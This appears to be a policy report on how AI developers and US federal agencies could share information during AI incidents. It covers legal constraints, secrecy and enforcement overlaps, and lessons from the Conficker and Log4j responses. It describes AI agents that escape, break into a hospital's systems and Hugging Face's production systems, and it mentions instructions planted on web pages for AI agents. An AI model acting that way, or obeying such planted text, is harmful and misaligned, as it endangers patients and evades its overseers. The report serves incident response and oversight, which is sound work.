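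The Fourth Amendment generally requires officials to get a warrant before they search private property, unless the owner consents or an emergency leaves no time. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission before it deleted hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers. Officials can't avoid this rule by asking a company to search for them. If CISA told the cloud provider to read another customer's files, a court might treat the provider as the government's agent. In the 02:24 message, the developer makes the request and the provider has its own reasons to look for misuse of its credentials, so a court is much less likely to see it that way.

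The First Amendment limits how much officials can pressure others to remove content. An official can ask a website to remove a leaked description of how the agent escaped. But the request may become unlawful coercion if the official hints that the website will lose a federal contract for refusing.

### Money from Congress

Federal officials can't spend money that Congress has not provided. Under the Antideficiency Act, they usually can't accept volunteers' work either, unless the volunteers waive payment beforehand. The Act makes an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property, so CISA could probably accept a borrowed analyst's help while the hospital's operations were at risk. A waiver signed in advance would avoid a dispute over whether the exception applied. Agencies also generally can't sign an open-ended promise to cover another member's losses, though many companies include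 one in their standard contracts.

When Congress fails to pass a budget, most of an agency's work stops. For the shutdown of autumn 2025, CISA planned to keep only about a third of its staff at work. Another funding lapse in early 2026 made it postpone public meetings on its new rules for reporting cyber incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the final rules to be delayed too (*CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). A channel that depends on CISA therefore needs a written statement of which services would continue during a shutdown.

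### Can an official promise confidentiality?

An official can't guarantee that a developer's message will stay secret. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. It may withhold information that falls under any of nine exemptions, six of which matter most here, but it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt information.

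| FOIA exemption | What it covers | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified information | An intelligence report on who stole the credential |
| 3 | Information that another law protects | Threat indicators shared under the 2015 Act |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | The design of the developer's test environment |
| 5 | Internal government deliberations | A draft warning that CISA sends to the FBI, but usually not its emails with the developer |
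| 6 | Personal privacy | Patients' names |
| 7 | Law enforcement records whose release would cause certain harms | Notes that could reveal an informant |

The developer could get stronger protection from the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which will still apply if the 2015 Act lapses. It exempts qualifying information about threats to critical infrastructure from FOIA and state public-records laws. It also bars agencies and private plaintiffs from using such information directly in civil lawsuits without the sender's consent, if it was submitted in good faith. The sender has to volunteer the information to Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, and attach a short statement asking for protection. The engineer can warn CISA by phone first and send the written statement within a reasonable time. The 2002 Act fits a break-in at a hospital well, but it probably doesn't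 cover an agent that harms nobody outside its developer.

Officials must also preserve their messages. Under the Federal Records Act, an official who does government business on a private account must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. Agencies may destroy records only on an approved schedule. In March 2025, senior officials, including Pete Hegseth, discussed a military strike in a group chat on Signal, where some messages were set to disappear. A watchdog group sued, and a federal judge ordered the officials to preserve the messages they still had.

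The channel's messaging system should therefore never delete officials' messages automatically. An agency also can't simply agree to erase patient data 30 days after the incident, as private members might, so the easiest solution is not to send the agency any patient data.

The Privacy Act of 1974 may limit what an agency can tell others from the personal records it holds. The Act covers records about citizens and permanent residents that the agency looks up by name or another identifier. Officials generally need the written consent of the person a record is about to disclose it. They can disclose it without consent in compelling circumstances affecting someone's health or safety, if they then send notice to the last known address of the person the record is about. They can also disclose records without consent for "routine uses" that the agency has announced in advance, so CISA could publish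 a routine use for warning victims of AI incidents.

### Meetings behind closed doors

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs groups of outsiders that give agencies collective advice. It generally requires public notice, open meetings and balanced membership. For example, a notice published on 8 June in the government's official journal (Federal Register, 2026) announced that a communications security council would meet on 23 June. Anyone could attend or watch online.

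A call about the hospital's booking system would not need 15 days' notice, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover groups that are mainly operational or meetings held only to exchange facts. But if developers met CISA every month and jointly recommended new triggers, they might become an advisory committee. They would then have to discuss their weaknesses in public, unless the agency found a legal basis for closing the meeting.

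For almost 20 years, infrastructure companies avoided this problem through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which Homeland Security had exempted from FACA. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem abolished CIPAC in March 2025. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* reports that CISA's JCDC continued to operate, but the 16 sector councils could no longer legally advise the government in private. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings.

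The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began on 1 July 2026. The department's notice again exempted the councils from FACA, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The exemption still does not protect documents from FOIA requests.

The main change is that CISA's director now approves or removes every member, whereas industries used to choose their own representatives. FDD thinks this could help CISA bring people together faster. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official who now runs a cross-sector industry group, reports concerns that more federal control could make discussions less candid. It adds that the founding notice leaves record-keeping, ethics and meeting procedures to later bylaws.

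Members could use an ANCHOR-CI council to agree on triggers and forms, but a later secretary could abolish the framework, as Noem did with CIPAC. Members should therefore put the channel's rules in a separate contract that would survive if the framework were abolished. They would also need someone at CISA to negotiate it. A witness quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) told a hearing that CISA could not set up such agreements without its partnership office, which had suffered cuts.

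### When the helper is also the enforcer

Besides its planned reporting system for developers, the Super Intelligence Force intends to set up a committee, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The same task force will therefore help collect developers' warnings and coordinate the agencies that may punish those developers.

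FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has both roles, because he also helps lead the task force. In October, soon after the task force demanded prompt disclosure from developers, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as it confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

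There is no evidence that the FTC used anything the companies had told the task force in confidence. The incidents were already public, and a consumer protection agency had good reason to look into them. But a developer's lawyer will notice that the same official asked for openness and then demanded documents. Ferguson could ease that concern by stating in writing whether FTC investigators may see reports made to the task force.

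The Justice Department has created a similar overlap. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which he announced on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, its six functions include organising criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeping investigations from interfering with each other, recommending enforcement priorities and developing guidance for prosecutors. It is also the department's main contact with the White House task force.

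If asked, prosecutors should notify the Department of Justice's new task force on AI misuse when they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that they can skip notification if public safety is in imminent danger or evidence might disappear. The FBI, the Antitrust Division and the National Security Division all have representatives on the task force.

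This task force could help during an incident by supplying a single duty officer who can speak for the whole department. The cloud provider would need to reach such a person if, for example, it wanted to cancel the stolen credential at once but the FBI wanted to keep it working for another hour to trace whoever is using it. It is unclear whether the task force will supply a duty officer, or whether prosecutors could use what developers tell that officer.

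A frank incident report could be important evidence in a prosecution. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points out that the main US computer crime law covers some reckless damage, and that a company could be exposed under it if it deliberately disabled a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. Prosecutors would still have to show intentional access without authorisation, which is difficult when no person chose the target. But if an engineer writes in the report that "we had turned the filters off for this test", that is evidence of what the company knew.

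Federal agencies also can't speak for the states. In August, Alabama's attorney general began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). In its later complaint, California contrasts the more than 80 incidents OpenAI admitted to investigators with the 27 it had made public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News.

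### A wall, limits on use, or full sharing

An agreement could handle the 02:24 message in three ways.

| Arrangement | What happens to the message | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wall | Responders keep it from prosecutors and regulators | The developer can be frank | Investigators may learn of a crime too late |
| Limits on use | Enforcers may read it but must gather their own evidence | Police can help at once | Lawyers will argue over what led to the evidence |
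| Full sharing | Responders pass it to every interested agency | Few crimes go unnoticed | The developer may call later or leave things out |

American aviation partly separates incident reporting from enforcement. Pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator has promised not to use these reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

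In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre helps victims but does not regulate them. In 2023 it agreed with the data protection regulator not to pass on what an organisation had told it in confidence without asking that organisation first. It is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which the UK's freedom of information law does not cover. For advanced AI, the EU combines the two roles in its AI Office, which receives developers' reports of serious incidents and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

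If staff misunderstand a wall between two kinds of work, they may block cooperation that it allows. In late August 2001, FBI intelligence staff were looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped to hijack a plane two weeks later. An agent on a criminal case asked to join the search, but colleagues told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal work forbade it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that they had misunderstood the rules and that he could have taken part. An officer on night duty at CISA could make a similar mistake if the rule on calling the FBI were ten pages long.

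The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the law behind CISA's delayed rules, limits how the government can use the reports it receives. Infrastructure operators will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. Regulators generally can't base a penalty on information they obtained solely from such a report. If an operator fails to report and CISA has to subpoena the information, the operator loses that protection, and CISA may pass the information to prosecutors and regulators. The law mainly concerns attacks on the reporting organisation's own systems, so it fits the hospital group better than the developer.

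Limits on use are also the best choice for an AI channel. In the hospital case, the responders may need the FBI within minutes, and a strict wall would make them hesitate. Full sharing would give a developer good reason to consult its lawyers before calling. The agreement should add two rules simple enough for a tired officer to remember. Officers must report any danger to life to whoever can help, and no officer may work on both the response to an incident and a case about it. Everyone on a call should also state their role, since an FBI agent may be there to help the victim or to investigate the caller.

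### When an agency knows something it cannot say

Secrecy can also delay information that a developer needs. At 02:54 the developer still doesn't know whether anyone instructed its agent to enter the hospital's system. Suppose the NSA has learned by spying on a foreign intelligence service that the service hid instructions for AI agents on three web pages. The developer urgently needs the addresses of those pages to protect its other agents, but the NSA may fear that sharing them would reveal how it got them.

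To see classified information, a person must normally have a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know that particular information. The background investigation for a clearance can take months, and normally only US citizens are eligible, which excludes many AI engineers. Agencies have three main ways around these obstacles.

| Method | How it would work here | Main drawback |
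|---|---|---|
| Declassified summary | The NSA sends the three addresses and advises developers to block them, without giving the source | Officials may remove a detail that responders need |
| Cleared staff | A cleared employee reads the full report in a secure room | The employee may be unable to explain it to the engineers who run the agents |
| One-time briefing | A senior official lets someone without a clearance hear part of the secret | Someone with authority must approve it, and the listener cannot pass it on |

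Intelligence agencies often include a releasable summary in a secret report, below a line called the tearline. This works well in an emergency because responders can block a list of addresses without knowing who discovered them. The NSA could write the summary at the same time as the report, so that nobody has to start declassifying during an emergency.

One-time briefings suit decisions that depend on who is behind an attack. In 2013, the FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances and briefed them by video at its field offices about attacks on their websites. The attacks had been going on for months by then, a delay that would be far too long in the hospital case. The 2009 executive order on classified information allows faster disclosure. In an emergency, an agency head or a delegate may share secrets with people without clearances if this is necessary to respond to an imminent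 threat to life or to defend the country. Agencies should have one of those delegates on call every night.

Large developers could keep a few cleared employees on their night rosters, but a small company or a hospital probably couldn't. The host should have its own cleared staff who can ask an agency, on a member's behalf, for a version of classified information everyone can use.

### Terms for the advance agreement

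The table compares a private developer with a US federal agency and suggests a clause for each mismatch.

| Matter | Developer | Agency | Clause to agree in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Serves its owners and customers, within the law | Serves the public, within the powers that Congress has granted | Each member lists what it can legally do in an emergency and what it cannot |
| Secrecy | May reveal its own secrets if it chooses | Must release many records and withhold classified ones | The developer marks what it wants protected; agencies aim to send a usable summary of any relevant secret within 30 minutes |
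| Speed | An engineer can stop an agent in minutes | An officer may need a superior's or lawyer's approval | Duty officers have written authority to send warnings on their own |
| Liability | Victims, customers and regulators can take it to court | Has immunity from many negligence claims | Agencies' technical advice is optional, and a shared fund covers damage from advice given in good faith |
| Money | Can spend at once | Can spend only what Congress has provided | The fund pays urgent costs first, and each agency's share has a fixed limit |
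| Accountability | Answers to its board, investors and regulators | Answers to Congress, the courts and internal watchdogs | All members contribute to one factual review, with a public version |
| Power to compel | Can cut off its own agents and users | May have subpoenas, warrants or fines | Officials state their role when they join, and responders take no part in enforcement over the same incident |

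## Have such channels worked in exercises and real emergencies?

Members can't tell from an agreement alone whether their messages will get through at night or whether those messages will reduce the damage. There is no public record of a shared channel handling a serious AI incident. The nearest evidence comes from two exercises that CISA ran in 2024 and from the responses to two cyber emergencies, the Conficker worm of 2008 and the Log4j software flaw of 2021.

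### CISA's AI exercises

In June 2024 CISA's JCDC held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents, in which participants talked through their decisions in an invented emergency. CISA brought more than 50 experts to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. They came from 15 companies and several US agencies, while the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. CISA named 13 of the companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The named participants did not include Anthropic, Google or any hospital.

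The scenario was a multi-stage cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA wanted to learn what counts as an AI incident, what information participants would need from one another, and how companies and agencies should work together. Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the second exercise later that year, which added infrastructure operators and tested a draft of CISA's playbook. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, and CISA credits them with shaping the final version. The agency does not appear to have published the draft or a list of changes, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the playbook the exercises improved.

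*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) reports the most concrete result. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said the first exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at the companies and the companies learn whom to contact in government. Knowing this is useful, as OpenAI's email to a Medicare inbox showed, but the knowledge is lost when people change jobs. A participant from Cisco drew more general lessons, such as the importance of trust and of exchanging information quickly and securely.

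None of these accounts reports how long decisions took, how many messages people misunderstood, or how teams with the playbook compared with teams without it. CISA apparently hasn't published an after-action report on the AI exercises, though it did publish one on a different cyber exercise, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). The format also left out much of what goes wrong in practice. Everyone was in one building for a planned meeting, so the exercises didn't test, for example, whether a hospital would answer its phone at night.

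In the blog post *Thoughts*, Lucas, who appears to have attended one of the exercises, praises CISA's work but doubts that "information sharing" is a precise enough goal. A large group may contain a company's customers, competitors and suppliers, and even two government departments may have different missions and data. Lucas could imagine working with any of the participants in the right situation, but found it hard to define one set of rules for sharing with all of them at once. This supports deciding what each type of member sees, as in the hospital case, instead of sending everything to everyone. Companies may also stay quiet because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits, in which case another channel would not help.

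Lucas also suspects that AI incidents need few special arrangements, because fields such as health care and finance can adapt the ones they have. That may be true of the hospital's own recovery, but it is less convincing for the first call, because the hospital has no existing arrangement with the developer to adapt.

It is unclear whether governments and developers held comparable exercises in 2025 or 2026. NIST's plans include tabletop exercises, but it has not announced any results.

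### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier, but many people had not installed the fix. On the night it appeared, the number of infected computers probing one research institute's sensors rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000. These figures come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security.

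Every day the infected computers calculated the same list of 250 new web addresses and tried to connect to them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of these addresses to send instructions to millions of machines. Researchers worked out how the worm made the list, which allowed defenders to register the addresses first. A security company had tried this in 2008 against another network of infected computers, but it ran out of money after about two weeks and the criminals regained control.

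In January 2009 a small group of researchers, most of whom already knew one another, began coordinating by email. The working group eventually listed 30 members, including Microsoft, antivirus companies, one university (Georgia Tech) and the companies that run address endings such as .com and .info. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, also joined and waived its registration fees. Members communicated by email and conference call. They also used "sinkhole" servers, which received the infected computers' connections in place of the malware's author and recorded where they came from. Members kept the data at Georgia Tech because competing companies regarded the university as neutral.

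By 12 February, when it was publicly announced, the group had registered every address the worm would use for the next ten days. The worm's author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the organisations that managed those endings to help. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of them, and used whatever contacts it could find. It sent each a briefing that explained the threat and what to do. A few replied that their national rules did not allow them to help, but the vast majority cooperated. China, which the group had expected to be difficult, agreed quickly. On 1 April, when the new version began looking for instructions, the group blocked every address.

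The response also had serious failures:

- **Missed addresses.** In March the group failed to register two or three addresses (the review gives both figures), mainly through human error, and the author used the gaps to upgrade more machines. Many members were volunteers with full-time jobs and had little time to check the lists. In all, nearly a million computers received the new version.
- **A way round the block.** The new version also let infected computers update one another directly. In April the author used this to install fake antivirus software.
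- **Clean-up.** A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried its older versions. Some hospital equipment caught it again from USB sticks after staff had cleaned it.
- **Secrecy.** The main email list grew to at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams with their own lists.
- **Government.** The federal cyber emergency team joined the list only in mid-March. Members complained that officials took information and gave little back.

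When asked what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, members most often said to prepare for a longer effort. They most often recommended that future groups have shared tools and support to help companies work together on new threats. Some suggested hiring two or three people for the daily work. One member thought that Zeus, a rival piece of malware, had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker.

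### The response to Log4j

Log4j is a free component that programmers build into other software to record what that software does. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an attacker could take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The engineer privately reported the flaw to the volunteers who maintain Log4j, but it became public on 9 December, a day before their fix was ready. This account draws on *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to learn from major cyber incidents.

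CISA used the JCDC, then only a few months old, to bring together security companies, large technology companies and federal agencies, and opened several Slack channels. Companies and government shared technical evidence in one, and another was only for the agencies. On 13 December CISA launched a public web page with advice and a list of affected products that outside researchers helped to extend. Four days later it ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks.

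JCDC members gave CISA 17 threat analyses days before publishing them, along with some material they never published. One member said that the Slack channels helped information flow in both directions. The volunteers who fought the Conficker worm had rarely managed such a two-way exchange with the government.

Even with a clear warning, most organisations faced a long search, because nobody had a complete list of the software that contained Log4j. Many people first heard of the flaw on Twitter, where unchecked advice sometimes appeared before the official version. CISA also passed on some advice it had not checked, and told readers to verify it. Researchers kept finding related flaws, so the volunteers had to release three more versions by 28 December. One federal department spent 33,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 16 people, protecting its own networks. By July 2022, many organisations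 had still not fixed all their copies of Log4j.

### Did better communication reduce the harm?

Both emergencies turned out less badly than many experts had feared, but the evidence that people communicated is much stronger than the evidence that their communication prevented damage.

| | Evidence of communication | Evidence of less harm |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI exercises | Companies and agencies learned whom to contact | None published |
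| Conficker | Members got most of more than 100 national address registries to help | Blocking stopped most updates, but millions of computers remained infected |
| Log4j | CISA received 17 analyses days early and shared a list of affected products | Attackers used the flaw less than experts predicted, but nobody has reliable totals |

The people who had done the work often judged its success. The Rendon Group relied on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft. CISA's director commissioned the Log4j review, and CISA supplied resources for it, although the board also consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals.

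Counting the harm is difficult too. Five days after the Log4j flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. Some came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems, and the figure does not measure how many attempts succeeded. The Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but many organisations did not collect the information that would reveal one.

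It is harder to work out what would have happened without the channel. Conficker's author never launched a major attack. The working group may have prevented one, but the author may also have been scared off by the news coverage or never planned an attack. The defenders' actions also changed the author's behaviour. Four days after the group announced itself, a new version of the worm appeared that could update without contacting the blocked addresses.

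Comparing emergencies with and without a channel would not show whether channels work, because people communicate most when the danger is greatest. Suppose one hospital loses two appointments and makes one phone call, while another loses 2,000 and joins a call with 50 people. The second hospital communicated more because it was hit harder, and the call did not cause the damage.

Comparisons within a single emergency are more convincing. When the Conficker group missed an address, infected computers received the new version through it, but that route stayed closed when the group blocked the whole list. This is good evidence that the blocking worked, though it can't show what Conficker's author would have done with control of the machines. In the Log4j case, the companies' later publications show that CISA gained several days, but not whether anyone used those days to stop a break-in.

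The board found that the organisations that coped best with Log4j knew where they used it and had skilled staff and well-practised procedures. They would probably have done better than others even without a Slack channel. A hospital with no list of its systems may get an excellent warning and still not know what to switch off.

### What carries over to AI incidents

AI developers may be easier to coordinate than the internet's address registries were. Only a few companies control the leading closed models, so a duty officer may need half a dozen phone numbers instead of more than a hundred. Each company can also take milder steps than switching its model off, such as blocking certain users, capping the model's hourly output or removing one of its abilities (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment corrections*). In one example from the paper, a developer restricts most customers but exempts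 pre-approved emergency services. Participants in a channel could request a narrow restriction like this, which a developer is more likely to accept quickly than a complete shutdown.

AI incidents can move faster than these responses did. Conficker's opponents set up their email list 68 days after the worm appeared, and CISA published its list of affected products four days after the Log4j flaw became public. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for at most three days, so a group that starts organising after the first alarm would probably miss a similar incident altogether. Conficker's opponents kept ahead of the attacker only where they acted in advance, by registering addresses days before the worm would use them. The closest equivalent for AI is to exchange if-then plans beforehand, so that the cloud provider already knows which connections to block.

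Evidence about an AI agent is also harder to get. Any researcher could capture a copy of Conficker and study it, and one institute published an important analysis before joining the working group. Log4j's code was public. An agent's transcript may exist only on its developer's servers, so a channel can be more useful than it was in 2009, but it can achieve much less if the developer shares nothing.

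Having one source also makes errors harder to catch. Officials sometimes presented the Conficker group's research in classified briefings without credit, and a member warned that this repetition could be mistaken for independent confirmation. If the cloud provider, CISA and the FBI all tell the hospital that the agent has stopped, they may all be repeating what one engineer told them. Naming the source of each fact, as the 02:24 message does, would let the hospital see this.

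The Conficker group cut off most of the worm author's instructions but could not clean the infected machines, and the Log4j board expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer. Open-weight models pose a similar problem because nobody can recall downloaded copies, and O'Brien and colleagues consider restrictions on such models largely unenforceable. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, channel members may never be able to confirm that every copy has stopped, so they would need another condition for standing down, such as a week without new victims.

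### Measures for the next exercise

An exercise could provide better evidence if its organisers recorded a few simple measures.

| Measure | How to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a named person | From the first attempt until someone with authority to act replies | It took 35.5 hours for anyone even to open OpenAI's email about Medicare |
| Time to a shared account of the facts | From the first alarm until every team separately gives the same correct answers to a short list of questions | At least 44 minutes in the hospital case, since the 02:54 update still corrected a login time |
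| Share of messages needing clarification | Messages whose recipient has to ask what they mean, divided by all messages | 3 out of 20, or 15% |
| Time to an agreed action | From the first alarm until the organisations involved accept the same plan | The hospital and the cloud provider both accept 03:15 as the time to cancel the credential |

The questions for the second measure could include whether the agent has stopped, which systems it entered and what could go wrong before 08:00. In an exercise, unlike in a real emergency, the organisers know the right answers because they wrote the scenario, so they can tell when teams have quickly agreed on something false.

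Speed alone would be a poor target, because the cloud provider could score well by cancelling the credential at 02:30, while the hospital's staff were still printing the appointments. The scenario should therefore include consequences, such as the number of patients who would miss treatment under each decision. The organisers could then measure harm as well as communication, although the measure of harm would only be as realistic as their assumptions.

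Participants should work from their usual places, and at least one exercise should start at night without warning. Some people on the contact list should be unavailable so that their deputies have to act. Otherwise, the time recorded for reaching a named person will mostly reflect how quickly people answer a call they are expecting.

Organisers could also test whether the channel helps. They could take six similar teams, give three of them, chosen at random, the channel's directory and forms, let the other three use ordinary phone calls and email, and run the same scenario with all six. If the channel had no effect, the three teams using it would still be the three fastest by chance one time in 20. With four teams on each side, the chance of the four using it being the fastest would fall to one in 70. Each team would need different people, because anyone who had already seen the scenario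 would have an advantage.

Even a well-designed test would leave out some of the pressure of a real incident, because participants don't expect to be sued over a simulated one. The developers' own lawyers should still take part, and the organisers should time how long the lawyers take to approve the first message.
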